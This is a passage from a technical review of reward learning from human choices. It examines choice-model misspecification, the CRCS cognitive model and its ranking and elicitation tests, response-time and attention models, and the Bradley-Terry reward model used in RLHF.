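A learner that fixes the form of the choice model will almost certainly get it somewhat wrong. In their 2023 paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied which differences between the assumed and the true model leave the inferred reward function essentially unharmed. Their answer for the exponential formula is fairly reassuring. If the learner only needs to know which actions are best, people may deviate from the formula in many ways as long as they take the best action most often.

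This result holds only if the assumed model can reproduce the true behaviour and the learner knows that behaviour exactly. Decoys violate the first condition for a Bradley-Terry learner, because no single set of utilities reproduces both the Paris and London splits. A strong decoy can also make the worse of two similar options more popular. CRCS also fails the first condition unless its theory is exactly right, because its 14 numbers for voting districts can't match every possible pattern of choices.

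Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied how much errors in the human model affect the inferred reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023). They constructed cases in which a tiny bias in behaviour leads to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

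The Bradley-Terry formula shows how both results can hold. If a share $p$ of people choose the first of two options, the inferred utility gap and its sensitivity to $p$ are

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dp} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} .$$

The sensitivity is 4 near an even split, so a bias that shifts one percentage point of the choices changes the inferred utility gap by only 0.04. The sensitivity is much greater near unanimity, where a bias that raises a share from 99% to 99.9% increases the gap from 4.6 to 6.9.

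The theorem mainly requires that the log-likelihood, as a function of the reward parameters, has a single peak and curves down clearly on every side. A Bradley-Terry model with a linear utility function meets this condition if choices are not too one-sided and the attributes vary independently enough. CRCS does not meet it because its likelihood has several local optima, so the theorem does not guarantee that a small error in the CRCS theory causes only a small error in the inferred weights.

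### What a correct assumption makes possible

If the choice model is right, a learner can recover values even from people who are wrong about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two people who wanted to reach the same goal but chose differently because they had different beliefs about their environment. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. But the simulated people followed the exponential formula that the learner assumed, so the result applies to real people only if they follow it too.

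*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on how much the observer assumes about the person's choices. The person is still finding out what they like, for example by trying different genres of film. Suppose the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. In the simplest version of the problem, the observer can then do well by guessing that the person's latest choice is the best option. The observer's total loss is at most one unit more than the limit on the person's own total loss. But the observer can't learn how good the other options are, because the person may stop choosing them.

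Now suppose the person keeps choosing by the exponential formula, using estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer can then recover every option's reward, up to a constant, by counting how often the person picks each one. Mistakes are informative because the observer knows the rule that produces them. CRCS relies on the same principle, since how often people choose the second-best hotel indicates how close it is to the best. A learner with the wrong rule for mistakes will misestimate the gap between the two hotels.

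### A test against independent rankings

De Peuter and colleagues could compare inferred utilities with human judgements other than choices in only one case. Kaufman and colleagues, who collected the pairwise choices in District-Smart, had also asked small groups to rank the voting districts in each of six sets by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues inferred the utility weights from all the pairwise choices, ranked the districts in each set by inferred utility, and measured how well these rankings agreed with the human ones.

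Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. It checks every pair of items and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$). If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Four districts make six pairs. If people rank them A, B, C, D and the model ranks them A, C, B, D, only B and C are in the wrong order, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A similar example in evaluma's *Rank Sensitivity*, a page of software documentation, swaps the second and fourth items. This gives the order A, D, C, B, which reverses three of the six pairs, so $\tau = 0$. The score ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

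For LCL, CRCS and LC-CRCS, De Peuter and colleagues added regularisation, a penalty that keeps some parameters near values chosen in advance. The table gives the average $\tau$ over the six sets. The last column gives the share of pairs in the right order, calculated from each model's main score as $(1+\tau)/2$.

| Model | Without regularisation | With regularisation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
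| Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | – | 58% |
| Bower and Balzano | 0.22 | – | 61% |
| LCL | −0.36 | 0.29 | 64% |
| CRCS | −0.17 | 0.62 | 81% |
| LC-CRCS | −0.04 | 0.53 | 76% |

The two models based on the cognitive theory do far better than the others on the regularised scores. This is the most direct evidence that CRCS can recover what people think and not just predict what they choose, so the details of the test matter a lot.

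### How much the regularisation contributed

Without regularisation, LCL, CRCS and LC-CRCS all predicted new choices between districts better than the Bradley-Terry model, but they ranked the districts worse than it did, and worse than chance. The Paris and London example also shows that a model can predict choices better while inferring worse values. De Peuter and colleagues do not report how well the regularised models predict choices, so no single fitted version of CRCS has been shown to beat the Bradley-Terry model at both prediction and ranking.

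LCL's poor score may be partly due to ranking the districts by its weights alone, which leaves out any curvature in the utility function that its matrix has approximated. A heavy penalty on the matrix pushes LCL back towards the Bradley-Terry model and makes the weights easier to interpret. De Peuter and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 75.

De Peuter and colleagues chose the regularisation strength using one of the six rankings, then scored the models on all six. Reusing that ranking can't explain most of CRCS's lead, because even if the chosen settings had reproduced it perfectly, the average for the other five would still be about 0.55. More seriously, they chose the settings using the kind of evidence that was supposed to be reserved for the test. A reward learner usually has only choices to learn from, and without a ranking to guide the settings, CRCS scored −0.17.

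The settings are also hard to justify. De Peuter and colleagues suspected that the models had distorted their weights to fit disagreements between participants about compactness. They therefore used one prior that kept the calculation noise very close to 25, so that the noise would absorb the disagreements, and another that kept the ordinal error rate near zero. They support the second prior by noting that Howes and colleagues fixed this rate at zero in an experiment, but the best fit to Wedell's gambles had a rate of 0.1.

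A rough calculation suggests that, under the theory, the noise would not produce the disagreement between people that it was meant to represent. The weights have length 1 and the model measures the six attributes in standard deviations, so the utilities of two districts typically differ by one or two units. With a noise of 25, a person's calculations would favour the better district only about 52% of the time, even if it were better by two units. Someone with such unreliable calculations would do best to ignore them and rely on the attribute comparisons, which the other prior makes almost free of error. The theory then predicts that everyone shown the same pair will nearly always choose the same district.

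The neural network may predict something else if De Peuter and colleagues did not retrain it for such a high noise level. Either way, it is hard to attribute the high score to the theory's account of perception. CRCS may have done well because it relied mainly on which district was higher on each measure and little on how much higher, which would limit the influence of a few very oddly shaped districts. Researchers could check this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same higher-or-lower comparisons.

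De Peuter and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical model would handle disagreement better. In this model, each person has their own weights, which vary around an average. The ranking test would still require some agreement, because a single ranking can't be right for everyone if people mean different things by "compact".

### The reported significance

De Peuter and colleagues report that CRCS and LC-CRCS were significantly more consistent with the rankings than the other models, with $p < 0.001$, using a Wilcoxon test across the six sets. Six pairs of scores can't produce such a small value. The most extreme possible result is that one model wins on all six sets, and if the models were equally good this would happen, in one direction or the other, with probability

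$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031 .$$

The unpaired version of the test also can't give a p-value below 0.001 with six scores per model, so the test must have included more data.

The repeated searches are the most likely source. De Peuter and colleagues ran the inference 25 times from different starting points, which would give 150 scores per model if they counted every search on every set. They do not explain what they pooled. The instructions for their code, AaltoPML's *Preference Learning with a human like model of choice*, give the command that runs the ranking test but do not describe the scores it compares.

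If the p-value comes from pooling the searches, it exaggerates the evidence. All 25 searches use the same choices and the same six rankings, so repeating them measures how reliably the search finds similar weights, not whether CRCS would also win with other districts or judges. Separate scores for each ranking would help, because a win on all six would still be moderately good evidence for the regularised model.

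### Response times

A learner that records more than the choice may be able to distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well. Response time is the easiest extra data to collect, and it could help because people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the drift diffusion model with two thresholds, one for each option. The evidence builds up at an average rate equal to the utility difference $d$. Let $z$ be 1 if the person chooses the first option and −1 if they choose the second, and let $t$ be the response time. With thresholds at ½ and −½,

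$$\mathbb{E}[z]=\tanh\frac{d}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{1}{2d}\tanh\frac{d}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} .$$

If everyone has these thresholds, the learner doesn't strictly need the times, because the choice shares alone determine $d$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The times become valuable when people differ in how cautious they are. Moving the thresholds to $a$ and $-a$ gives

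$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=2ad \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=\frac{d}{a},$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option. Choices reveal only the product of caution and utility difference, but choices and times together determine both. Suppose two groups of travellers each choose Paris 70% of the time, and one group takes four times as long. In this model the slower group is twice as cautious, and the difference in utility between the cities is half as large for them.

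Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone. The network applies one fixed linear rule to a summary of the person's choices, and no such rule can undo the curved relation between utilities and choices for everyone. A learner that fits each new person's weights directly does not have this limitation.

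The method was tested on data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. Given 16 earlier choices from a new group of people, a language model predicted their other choices with 63% accuracy without response times and 71% with them. With four earlier choices, the figures were 58% and 61%. Better predictions don't establish that the inferred utilities also improved. In simulations with the simplified network, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people from 78% to 89% but lowered it for familiar kinds from 94% to 88%.

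Outside the laboratory, response times also depend on how fast someone reads and how long the options are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within groups of comparable questions, such as those answered by the same person. It learns utilities that differ more between the two options when the choice was quicker. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance using 61% to 83% as much data.

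Kaufmann and colleagues also measure how closely the sizes of the inferred utility gaps follow the true ones. Kendall's $\tau$ does not measure these sizes, so a model could rank every district correctly and still be wrong about how much more compact one is than another. Their measure requires the true utilities, which researchers know only in simulations.

### Differences that people fail to notice

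Response times are harder to interpret when people overlook something important. In Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the log odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j).$$

Here $R$ is the value a person would assign after taking in all the relevant information. The attention multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ is how much of the difference in $R$ the person notices, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option on the list. A 60/40 split has log odds of 0.41, which could come from a difference of 0.41 that people fully notice or a difference of 4.1 of which they notice a tenth.

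Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate values, attention and defaults. For any values $R$ and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Even in a model without defaults, any values that rank the majority's choice higher in every comparison fit the data, because attention can be adjusted to match the size of each majority.

If attention varies between questions, a Bradley-Terry model can rank options incorrectly even when the majority chooses the better option in every pair. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The model then ranks B first, since B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

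The learner can detect this problem because no set of utilities fits all three shares, but it can't detect some other errors. For example, if a habit of favouring familiar brands adds a fixed amount to each brand's appeal, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly and the learner mistakes familiarity for value.

Xing looked for misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. In these votes, 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Uneven attention could cause this, but Xing acknowledges that pooling different voters and questions could too.

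Low attention also makes data much less informative. Suppose a learner must identify the better of two options that differ by one unit, with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, it needs at least 4 answers if people notice the whole difference, and at least 325 if they notice a tenth of it.

To see whether other signals could help, Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. Response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer, though they may have looked longer because they already favoured it.

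Xing concludes that response times can distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people don't notice. The experiment does not quite show this, because the differences between the bars were in plain view. In the drift diffusion model, an unnoticed difference makes evidence build up slowly, just as a small difference does. A researcher could therefore use choices and response times to estimate people's caution and the part of the difference they noticed, but not the part they missed. Estimating that part would require changing how much people notice, for example by pointing out a hidden fee to a randomly chosen half of them.

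### Where CRCS puts the problem

CRCS can infer one set of weights where an unconstrained model can't, because its assumptions rule out alternative explanations of the choices. It keeps the noise levels the same in every question, so it can't attribute a 60/40 split on one question to low attention to that question. It also has no defaults and gives everyone the same expectations about the options they will meet. Whether the inferred weights are right therefore depends on whether these assumptions are true. Even with these assumptions, the unregularised results for voting districts suggest that the model's structure was not enough to identify the right weights in practice.

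This still improves on assumptions that nobody can check. Researchers could measure the ordinal error rate directly by asking people which of two hotels costs more, and estimate the calculation noise by having them rate the same hotel several times. They could also ask people what prices and ratings they expect, as Ronayne and Brown did. A learner that used these measurements would have to infer fewer parameters from choices, and would not need a prior tuned to give sensible answers.

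The assumption that a decoy's influence is a distortion is harder to test, because it concerns which of a person's conflicting choices the learner should respect. Asking people doesn't fully settle that question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to a decision puzzle was rational. The participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

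## Choosing which questions to ask: replayed participants and simulated designers

So far, the choice models have learned from questions researchers had already chosen. A system that helps someone find a hotel or design a car can choose its own questions, and it has to choose them well because people will answer only a limited number. De Peuter and colleagues tested CRCS in this setting with the recorded answers of real people and with simulated designers. CRCS did well in both tests, but only the test on real answers compared it with other choice models.

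### Picking the most informative question

In active elicitation, the learner keeps a posterior over the utility weights $w$ and the noise parameters $\theta$. It repeatedly asks the question it expects to be most informative and updates the posterior with the answer.

The usual measure of how much a question teaches is its expected information gain. It uses entropy, $H$, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write it in two equivalent ways. If $D$ stands for the answers so far and $x$ for a possible next question,

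$$\begin{aligned}\text{gain}(x) &= H[w,\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[w,\theta \mid y, x, D] \\ &= H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{w,\theta}\,H[y \mid x, w, \theta].\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the expected drop in uncertainty about the person. The second line equals the first but is much easier to compute, because it involves only the probabilities of the possible answers. It is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's parameters.

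Suppose a learner thinks a traveller is equally likely to care mainly about price or mainly about ratings. The table shows three questions the learner could ask.

| Question | Picks the first hotel if price matters | Picks the first hotel if rating matters | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap hotel or a well-rated one | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Two almost identical hotels | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
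| A hotel that is better on both attributes, or a worse one | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

The learner can't predict the answer to the question about identical hotels, but it would learn nothing from the answer because the traveller would be guessing. A question is useful when the learner can't predict the answer but the traveller is sure of it. If the traveller picks the cheap hotel in the top row, the probability that price matters rises to 90%. Asking the same kind of question again would then gain only 0.21 bits.

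An older method, volume removal, lacks this distinction. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with identical options is optimal under volume removal. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better, which nobody can answer reliably.

Finding the best whole sequence of questions is generally intractable, so learners choose one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues show that, with a finite list of questions, this method collects at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if the learner may ask about three times as many questions as that sequence contains. They also derive a stopping rule, in which each question carries a penalty, such as for the person's time, and the learner stops when no remaining question is informative enough to outweigh its penalty.

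A question may have high information gain because it would reveal how carefully someone calculates, which is of little use to a booking site. Houlsby and colleagues show how to count only the information about selected parameters, which here would be the utility weights. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes information gain as the state of the art but cites earlier work showing that it can be the wrong objective when the goal is something other than certainty about the weights. For example, two travellers with slightly different weights may have the same best hotel, and a system that only has to book it doesn't need to tell them apart.

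### The particle filter

With CRCS there is no formula for the posterior, so De Peuter and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter. This is a long list of guesses, called particles, each of which is one combination of weights and noise parameters $(w_i,\theta_i)$. Each particle has a share $s_i$ of the total probability. When the person picks option $y$ from the set $x$, the learner multiplies each share by the probability that the particle gave to that choice, then rescales the shares so that they sum to one:

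$$s_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{s_i\,\hat q(y \mid x, w_i, \theta_i)}{\sum_j s_j\,\hat q(y \mid x, w_j, \theta_j)} .$$

The learner with two hypotheses about the traveller was a particle filter with two particles. De Peuter and colleagues used up to five million.

They did not refresh the list during a run, which is risky because every answer concentrates the probability on fewer particles. Five million equally likely particles represent about 22 bits of uncertainty. If 25 answers provide half a bit each, the remaining uncertainty is equivalent to about 860 equally likely particles, which is probably enough. If they provide one bit each, nearly all the probability will be on whichever particle happened to fit best before the last question is asked. Many particle filters avoid this by adding new particles close to those that fit well.

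### Replaying real participants

For the test with real answers, De Peuter and colleagues used the rental data of Dumbalska and colleagues, in which people chose the best-value property from sets of three. Each participant had answered between 530 and 1,060 questions. The learner started with no answers from a participant, picked the most informative question from their record, saw the recorded answer, and updated its posterior. It did this 25 times for each of 75 participants. De Peuter and colleagues excluded participants by the same rule as Dumbalska and colleagues.

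After each answer, they scored the model on all the remaining questions. The score was the expected likelihood, which is the average probability the model assigned to the option the participant had chosen. CRCS and LC-CRCS scored significantly higher than the Bradley-Terry model, Bower and Balzano's model and LCL at every step after the start ($p < 0.01$). LC-CRCS scored significantly higher than CRCS ($p < 0.05$), even after very few answers.

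De Peuter and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating the size of the lead, but their significance test implies a rough minimum. They used an unpaired t-test, which with 75 scores per model reaches $p < 0.01$ only if the averages differ by at least about 0.43 standard deviations. This is a substantial gap because participants differ a lot in how predictable they are. A paired test, which compares the models person by person, would probably have been more sensitive. De Peuter and colleagues ruled it out because each model leaves different questions unasked, although any two models share at least 95% of their unasked questions.

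The score is a weaker point because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose someone picks one of two options 70% of the time. A model that predicts 70% gets an average score of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, whereas a model that wrongly predicts 100% gets 0.70. Part of any lead could therefore come from more confident predictions rather than more accurate ones. This is a particular concern for LC-CRCS's lead over CRCS, because the weight shift in LC-CRCS can lengthen the weight vector and make choices look more decisive. De Peuter and colleagues also plotted the expected log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes, but their reported significance levels are for the expected likelihood.

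The replay also tested only predictions, not the inferred utilities, although the data allowed both. The instructions fixed how to trade a property's worth against its rent, so the correct weights on the two attributes are known to be equal in size and opposite in sign. De Peuter and colleagues do not report checking how quickly each model approached those weights.

Dumbalska and colleagues had designed the questions to cover every kind of context effect, so a model that includes such effects had more chances to outperform others than it would with an ordinary catalogue. No learner in the comparison asked random questions, so the replay doesn't show how much choosing questions carefully helped.

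### Why built-in effects help when data are few

LCL and CRCS had predicted the rental data almost equally well with hundreds of choices per person. With 25 or fewer choices per person, CRCS predicted clearly better, which De Peuter and colleagues attribute to its built-in context effects.

With two attributes, both models have six parameters to fit, so the number of parameters is not the reason. LCL has two weights and a matrix with four entries, while CRCS has two weights, the calculation noise, the ordinal error rate and two tolerances. Under nearly every plausible setting of the CRCS parameters, a dominated decoy helps its target. An LCL learner has to use questions to find out whether the decoy helps or hurts.

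LCL's initial disadvantage therefore depends on its prior for the matrix. A prior concentrated around zero makes LCL begin as a Bradley-Terry model, while a broad one makes it begin with strong context effects in random directions. De Peuter and colleagues list the priors for CRCS and LC-CRCS but not the one they gave LCL in the replay. A designer could also estimate the matrix from earlier users and use it as LCL's starting point for each new user. If context effects are mostly the same across people, this might close much of the gap without any cognitive theory.

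### The cost of each question

The better predictions came at a high price in computing time. The times per question in the table are averages over the 25 questions.

| Model | Time per participant | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 8 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Bower and Balzano | 10 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| CRCS | 20 hours | 48 minutes |
| LCL | 28 hours | 67 minutes |
| LC-CRCS | 40 hours | 96 minutes |

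The CRCS models also used two processor cores each, while LCL used one. Waiting 48 minutes for the next question is impractical for a live participant, so the method as tested works only on recorded answers.

The neural network is probably not the main cause, because LCL uses a simple formula and was slow too. Most of the computation goes into comparing the possible questions. To score 1,000 questions with five million particles, the learner has to compute choice probabilities five billion times before it asks anything. Considering only 50 random questions with 100,000 particles would take a thousandth of that computation, cutting the time from 48 minutes to about three seconds. The same data could be used to test whether the predictions would remain as good.

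### When a wrong model picks the questions

The right choice model matters more when elicitation is active. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that an active learner uses its model both to select data and to interpret them, so a wrong model can cause errors at both stages.

Tang and colleagues divide the learner's prediction error into three parts. The first is the error that even the best version of the model would make, and the second comes from having limited data. The third depends on how these two errors combine: it adds to the total when they point in the same direction and reduces it when they point in opposite directions. Expected information gain ignores this interaction, as well as whether the selected questions resemble those whose answers the model will later have to predict. They added both considerations to the selection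 rule, and in their experiments with wrong models the new rule beat rules that considered informativeness alone, representativeness alone, or the two together. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that models which expect noisier answers suffer less from active learning bias.

As a Bradley-Terry learner narrows down someone's weights, its most useful questions tend to involve options that it estimates the person values about equally. Farmer and colleagues found that decoys influence these choices most. The learner then treats the decoy's influence as evidence about the person's values.

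In the replay, each model learned from questions it had selected. The Bradley-Terry model may have done worse because its questions were worse, because its inferences from the answers were less accurate, or both. De Peuter and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving each model the questions selected by another. If the Bradley-Terry model predicted much better with questions selected by CRCS, a system could use CRCS, the slower model, to prepare a questionnaire in advance and the faster Bradley-Terry model to interpret the answers.

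### Three simulated design tasks

In the remaining experiments, De Peuter and colleagues used CRCS to recommend solutions to simulated designers. Each designer had hidden utility weights and noise parameters, and repeatedly picked a favourite from a few candidate designs.

| Task | What the designer wants | Utility function | Simulated designers | Questions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash structure | Thicknesses for the metal parts at the front of a car | Largest weighted distance from the ideal on three objectives | 300 | 50 |
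| Water drainage | A drainage network | Weighted sum of six objectives | 300 | 100 |
| Chemical synthesis | A series of reactions that makes a given molecule | Weighted sum of six properties | 100 | 50 |

For the crash structure, a design is a list $t$ of five thicknesses. If $g_i(t)$ is its result on objective $i$ and $z_i^*$ is the best possible result, the function is

$$f_w(t) = \max_{i \in \{1,2,3\}} w_i\,\lvert g_i(t) - z_i^* \rvert .$$

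This is the design's largest weighted shortfall on any objective, so lower values are better and the designer's utility is presumably its negative. It is not linear, unlike the weighted sums in the rest of De Peuter and colleagues' work, but CRCS can handle it because its networks are trained on whatever utility function the researcher supplies.

In the crash and drainage tasks, the learner generated 1,000 random questions with three designs each and asked the one with the highest expected information gain. After every answer, it recommended the design $\hat x$ with the highest expected utility under its posterior. De Peuter and colleagues measured the quality of this advice by the recommendation regret,

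$$\text{regret} = f_{w}(x^{*}) - f_{w}(\hat x),$$

where $w$ are the designer's true weights, $f_w$ is a utility that the designer wants to be high, and $x^*$ is the best design under those weights. Both designs came from a list, computed in advance, of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

Regret fell quickly in both tasks, with good recommendations after about ten questions. In the published plots, it ranges from roughly 0.05 down to 0.01 for the crash structure and from 0.025 to 0.005 for the drainage network. (De Peuter and colleagues give the number of crash simulations as 300, but their computing times imply 500.)

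The learner recovered the parameters less well. In the plots, the average error in the utility weights falls from about 0.5 to 0.2 for the crash structure, but only from about 0.45 to 0.3 for the drainage network. The error in the noise parameters falls by about a fifth to a quarter in both tasks. A learner can evidently give good advice while still quite uncertain about the person's parameters, because many weights lead to the same design or to one nearly as good.

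The synthesis task was more elaborate. Chemists use planning software to find a route, a series of reactions that turns available ingredients into a target molecule. De Peuter and colleagues modified AiZynthFinder, an open-source planner that scores routes mainly by the share of required molecules in stock. They replaced this score with a weighted combination of properties such as ingredient cost, the stability of intermediate products and the success rate of the reactions. One property was the output of a model trained on 47,055 routes from a chemistry journal.

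After inferring the weights of 100 simulated chemists, they planned routes to 100 molecules for each chemist, using both the original AiZynthFinder and a version personalised with the inferred weights. They then took the route that chemist would value most from each planner's top $k$. For every $k$ tested, up to ten, the personalised planner's route was better on average. The personalised planner found slightly fewer complete routes per molecule, 42.8 against 45.6.

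The reported p-value is below $10^{-52}$, but it means little. The original planner had no information about what the chemists wanted, so a planner that optimised even roughly for their goals should have beaten it. A more informative baseline would have been the modified planner with equal weights on all the properties, to show how much the questions contributed, or with weights inferred by a Bradley-Terry learner, to show how much CRCS contributed. The test also counted each chemist-molecule pair as independent evidence, although all 100 chemists shared the same molecules and the same routes from the original planner.

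### What simulated designers can establish

The simulated designers made their choices by sampling from $\hat q$, the same neural network that the learner used to interpret those choices. The learner's choice model was therefore correct by construction, and errors in the theory or the network could not make its inferences worse.

This test is still worth running because it could have failed. The questions might have been uninformative, the particle filter might have run out of good particles, or different weights might have produced such similar choices that no reasonable number of questions could separate them. The low regret shows that none of these problems seriously harmed the recommendations. The test also gives an optimistic estimate of how many questions a designer would have to answer.

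But the case studies don't show whether CRCS would serve real designers better than a simpler model, because De Peuter and colleagues ran no other choice model in them. Even in simulation, they could have measured how much ignoring context effects hurts performance by having a Bradley-Terry learner query the same designers. If its regret had fallen almost as fast, the extra computation for CRCS would be hard to justify for these tasks. They could also have simulated designers using a different theory of context effects, to test how much CRCS depends on its own theory being right.

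Studies with real users are feasible too. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), participants taught simulated and physical robots their preferences by answering 30 questions each, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal. Information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. In two of the tasks, the researchers then showed each participant two robot movements, each based on the rewards inferred with one of the methods. Having people compare a design recommended by CRCS with one recommended by a Bradley-Terry learner would directly test whether CRCS serves them better, even if their true weights are unknown.

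### Assistants that allow for a user's limits

Samuel Kaski, who helped develop CRCS, has since worked with Yifan Zhu and Sammie Katt on assistants that infer a user's mental limits and adapt their help to those limits. This work applies computational rationality to a series of actions instead of separate choices.

The assistant in *More Than Irrational*, from November 2025, helps simulated users with imperfect memories. A user walks through a T-shaped maze, looks at an object in a room at the bottom, and must remember it to pick the correct arm at the top. Each memory of the object has a fixed probability of disappearing at every step. Users who made the best of this limit behaved in recognisable ways. With perfect memory, they looked once and went straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they looked several times before leaving, and with a 70% chance they went back to check.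 Users who forgot everything at once guessed without looking.

These differences let the assistant infer the rate of forgetting from a user's movements. It used a nested particle filter, in which each guess about the rate has its own set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After 45 steps the average error had fallen by 90%, and after 100 steps it was 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, were hard to tell apart at first because they often led to the same movements.

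The assistant could then do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. Trained with reinforcement learning, it mostly left users with good memories alone and reminded moderately forgetful users just before the decisive turn. It told the most forgetful users where to go, since they would forget a reminder immediately. But as in the design studies, the simulated users behaved according to the assistant's own model of them. The assistant was also given the workings of the maze and the rule by which users forgot, so it only had to infer how fast they forgot.

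The other assistant deals with proposals that are hard to judge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to a design or a piece of code, which the user accepts or rejects. A sweeping change may be excellent but take too much effort to check. They model the probability of acceptance as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\,g(d)]\big),$$

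where $\Delta V$ is how much the user would gain from the change, $d$ is how far it departs from the current version, and $g$ turns that distance into an effort. The number $\rho$ is how strongly this effort puts the user off, $\kappa$ is how decisively they respond, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function of the Bradley-Terry model for two options. CRCS has no counterpart to this penalty, because it assumes that people judge every option with the same amount of noise, however complicated it is.

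Zhu and colleagues tested the assistant on a map with a short corridor that splits into four branches. The simulated user wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant doesn't know which one and has five proposals to get the user there. In the main test, the effort grows with the square of the distance and $\rho$ is 0.3. A proposal to jump straight to the correct end, six steps away, gains the user 9.5 units of value but carries a penalty of 10.8, so the user accepts it only 21% of the time. A proposal to go halfway along the correct branch gains 5.5 with a penalty of 4.8, and the user accepts it 67% of the time.

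The assistant plans two proposals ahead, accounting for what it would learn about the user from each possible reply. It brought users to their goal in 52% of 200 runs. An assistant that learned about the user but planned only one proposal ahead did so in 22%, and one that assumed an average user did so in 20%. Both kept suggesting long jumps that users rejected. When changes were easier to evaluate ($\rho = 0.18$), planning further ahead did not help.

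Zhu and colleagues also prove that in the model, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about the user's aversion to effort is one the user will probably reject, so the most informative proposal can be a poor suggestion. They built a second task in which starting with a revealing proposal helps. In this task, the full method reached the goal in 82% of runs, compared with 56% for a version that also planned two proposals ahead but ignored the information it would gain from the first reply.

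In the corridor, however, that simpler version reached the goal in 77% of runs, against 52% for the full method. Zhu and colleagues explain that replies in the corridor are informative anyway, so planning for what they will reveal is partly redundant. That could explain why this planning doesn't help, but not why success is 25 percentage points lower with it.

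## Comparisons of AI outputs: does the approach carry over?

Reward learning is best known for training language models, where people compare answers instead of hotels or voting districts. De Peuter and colleagues did not test CRCS on such comparisons but suggest doing so in future work. Its value there depends on whether the other answers on the screen influence raters the way decoys influence shoppers, and whether raters have stable utility functions to recover.

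### Where the Bradley-Terry model enters

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

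The Bradley-Terry model enters when developers train the reward model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the other one, the network minimises the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function of the Bradley-Terry model for two options. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, does without a separate reward model, but Xing points out that it assumes the same link between choices and reward.

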